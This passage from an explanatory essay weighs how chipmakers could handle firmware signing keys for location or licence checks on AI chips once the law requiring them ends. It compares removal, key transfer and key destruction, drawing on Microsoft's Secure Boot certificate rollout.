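Signed firmware without the function is usually better. It removes the control's flaws and still allows repairs to everything else, and owners can use attestation to confirm that the new version is running. If the key holder later tried to restore the function, owners who didn't depend on regular updates could refuse to install the update.

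A transfer mainly helps when owners distrust the manufacturer or the manufacturer is closing. But Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes to need substantial help from chip designers, because the designs are generally proprietary. Without that help, a custodian who holds the key could sign a repair but might not be able to write one. Aarne and Petrie point to open designs for security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outsiders can study. A control built on such a design would be easier for a new custodian to maintain.

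Changing keys on devices in use is also slow and risky. Microsoft began introducing its new certificates in 2023, and according to Centrum.cz it was still extending the automatic rollout in September 2026. Pratishtha reports that early tests found firmware problems on some devices that Microsoft and the manufacturers had to fix. From October 2025 until the old certificate expired, Microsoft also planned to return two signed copies of each approved program from outside developers, one for each generation of certificates. Some PCs can still fail to start if the owner resets the firmware to its original settings, which may lack the new certificate. Microsoft provides a recovery program, but somebody has to start each affected PC from a USB drive. In a data centre with thousands of chips, a similar mistake could take days to correct.

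Dividing the work between custodians also creates a security risk. Microsoft and the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the start-up standard, both publish the list of software that Secure Boot should refuse. Matrosov and Pagani found that the Forum's list lacked some of the entries in Microsoft's. Manufacturers who relied on the Forum's list left their devices open to a publicly known flaw for more than six months.

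Destroying the key makes the most sense when the chips are close to retirement, or when their owners fear the key holder more than they fear intruders. It is a poor choice for new chips connected to the internet, which may need repairs for years. Owners also have to trust that the key is gone, because they can't easily confirm that no copy survives in a backup or a former employee's files.

The best sequence for most owners is probably to immediately install firmware that lacks the control, keep the key for repairs while the chips are in wide use, and destroy the key when support ends. Until then, requiring several parties to sign each update would make misuse harder but slow urgent repairs. The manufacturer should announce the final update well in advance, because after it owners must isolate the chips, replace them or accept any unrepaired flaws.

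Designers could make the choice easier by giving keys narrower powers, as PC makers have done to some extent. On a PC, the keys that authorise changes to the lists of accepted and refused software can't replace the platform key. An AI chip could keep the control in a separate module with its own key. When the law ended, the manufacturer could remove the module and destroy that key, and still use another key to repair the rest of the firmware. This would work only if the chip rejected the same function in its ordinary firmware, which would be difficult because the chip would have to detect a location or licence check even if someone had written it differently.
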